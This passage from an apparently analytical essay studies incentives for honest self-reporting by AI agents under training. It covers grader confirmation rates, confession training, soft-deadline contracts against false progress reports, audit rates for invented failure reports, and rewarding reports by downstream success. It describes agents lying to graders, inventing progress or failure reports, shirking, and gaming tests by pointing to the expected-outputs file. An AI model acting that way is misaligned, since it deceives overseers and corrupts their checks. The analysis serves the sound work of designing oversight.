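A model that admits a cheat can show the grader where to look, so c may be much higher than d. If the grader confirms 95% of admitted cheats (c = 0.95) and finds only 40% of denied ones (d = 0.4), admission earns 0.95 and denial earns 0.60. But if the grader usually can't confirm a cheat even when the model points to it, with c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, admission earns 0.30 and denial earns 0.90, so training rewards lying.

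Honesty may generalise beyond what a grader can check. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. It also notes that training a model to confess could in theory make its ordinary work worse, because the training changes the same weights the model uses for that work. Its own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights and switches them off while the model writes its main answer.

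### Progress that only the agent can see

Overseers of long projects often have to rely on the agent's own progress reports. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports. In the paper's model, a project needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The principal can see the second, which completes the project, but only the agent knows whether the first has happened. The agent can also divert the project's funds for private benefit.

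With a single deadline, an agent who still needs both breakthroughs when the deadline is near will give up and shirk. The principal would like to dismiss such an agent early, but if the principal threatened to dismiss everyone who reports no progress, the agent would falsely report some.

The best contract uses a soft deadline. An agent who reports progress by that date gets a short, fixed period to finish. An agent who reports none goes on probation, and the principal may end the project at a random time until the agent reports progress. An honest report of no progress therefore leaves some chance of success, while an agent who falsely reports progress will probably run out of time. If breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one per month, an agent who needs one more has a 63% chance of finishing within a month, and one who needs two has a 26% chance.

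Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains by requiring a little effort, such as paperwork, to submit a progress report. The principal does worse when the agent cannot see its own progress, which fits Manso's finding that an explorer needs feedback.

Setbacks raise the opposite problem, because an agent who always got more time after reporting one would have a reason to make one up. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the sponsor responds to a late setback by choosing at random between cancelling the project and extending it.

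During training, an overseer can often check progress directly, for instance by running the tests, and then it doesn't need such a contract. When checking takes a lot of resources, the theory is useful because it links a claim that the overseer can't verify to a later result that it can. Random termination affects a policy less directly than it affects Green and Taylor's agent, because the policy must learn the consequences of termination from many rollouts.

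### Paying for reports of failure

A report explaining why a serious attempt failed could keep later attempts from repeating the mistake. For example, the programming agent might report that sorting the endings of the string is fast but that its program loses the last character of each answer. But an agent that wrote no program could make up a similar report.

Suppose an accurate report of a failure earns b, a serious attempt loses e through the length penalty, and the overseer audits a share a of the reports. An invented report loses L if audited. A serious failed attempt then earns b − e, and an invented one earns b − a(b + L) on average. The serious attempt does at least as well if

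a ≥ e / (b + L).

With b = 0.2, e = 0.15 and L = 1, auditing one report in eight is enough, assuming that audits always detect inventions.

An audit of this kind shows only that the failure happened, so the agent can still submit the empty function and truthfully report that it failed. If only accurate reports of failure earn b, a serious attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 0.15 / (1 − 0.2), or about 19%. If accurate reports of success also earn b, the threshold falls to 15%, the same as with no reward for reports. Rewarding accurate reports of either result therefore adds no reason to fail, but the reward for the report is no larger for the sorting program than for the empty function.

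To do that, the overseer could make the report available in a set of fresh attempts and set its reward to the rise in their success rate. If 10% succeed without the report and 30% with it, the reward is 0.2. A report of an invented failure would usually receive a reward of about 0, and so would a report that an empty function doesn't work. This resembles Manso's contract, which relies mainly on later success to distinguish exploration from shirking. The method also takes a lot of compute, because even when 64 attempts use the report and 64 don't, the measured improvement has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

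The fresh attempts also need a trusted check. If only the ordinary tests are used, a report with the location of the expected outputs file could raise the attempts' pass rate to 100%, and it would earn more reward than any honest account of a failure.
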